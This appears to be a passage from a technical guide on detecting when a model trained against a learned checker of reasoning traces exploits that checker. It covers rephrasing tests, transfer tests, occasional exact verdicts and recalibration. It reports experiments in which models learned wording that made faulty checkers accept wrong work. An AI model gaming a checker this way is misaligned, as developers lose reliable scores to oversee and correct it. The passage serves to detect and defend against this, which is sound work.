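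Rephrasing a trace tests whether its score depends on wording. The developer should rephrase traces from before and after training. If scores fall by the same amount in both sets, the checker is sensitive to rephrasing in general. If they fall much only in the later set, the model has learned wording that raises its score. With a graph checker, the developer should also redraw the graph from the new text and compare it with the old one. If the graph has changed, the program that draws it is probably responsible for the change in score. If the score has changed but the graph hasn't, the cause is probably features taken from the text. Even when rephrasing doesn't lower the scores, the checker may still reward bad reasoning, as the 57% result in Tiwari and colleagues' experiment shows.

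Tests on another subject and on traces from another model show how far the results extend. These tests also need traces from before training for comparison. If the checker does badly on a new subject even with traces from before training, it has failed to transfer, as the classifiers for attribution graphs did, and training did not cause the failure. If it does badly only with the trained model's traces, it is more likely that the model is exploiting the checker. If the checker works for one model but not for another of similar ability, it has probably learned the first model's style.

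When these tests reveal exploitation, occasional verdicts from a reliable source can help. In Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiments, using the exact checker at one step in ten largely repaired runs that had stalled, while runs that had collapsed needed it at every second step. But the models usually kept the feature that triggered false acceptances and combined it with correct work. A model could then be good at arithmetic while the faulty checker accepted nearly everything it wrote, right or wrong.

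The last test is to recalibrate on new labelled traces from the trained model, since its traces are no longer exchangeable with the old calibration set. If the new threshold is close to the old one and most correct traces still pass, the score remains useful for that model. Any further training against the score requires another calibration set. But the threshold may rise so far that hardly any traces pass. If ten of the 99 wrong traces in the earlier example had the highest possible score, the threshold would rise to that score and no trace could exceed it. The developer would then need a better score or an exact rule for the fault the model has learned to exploit.
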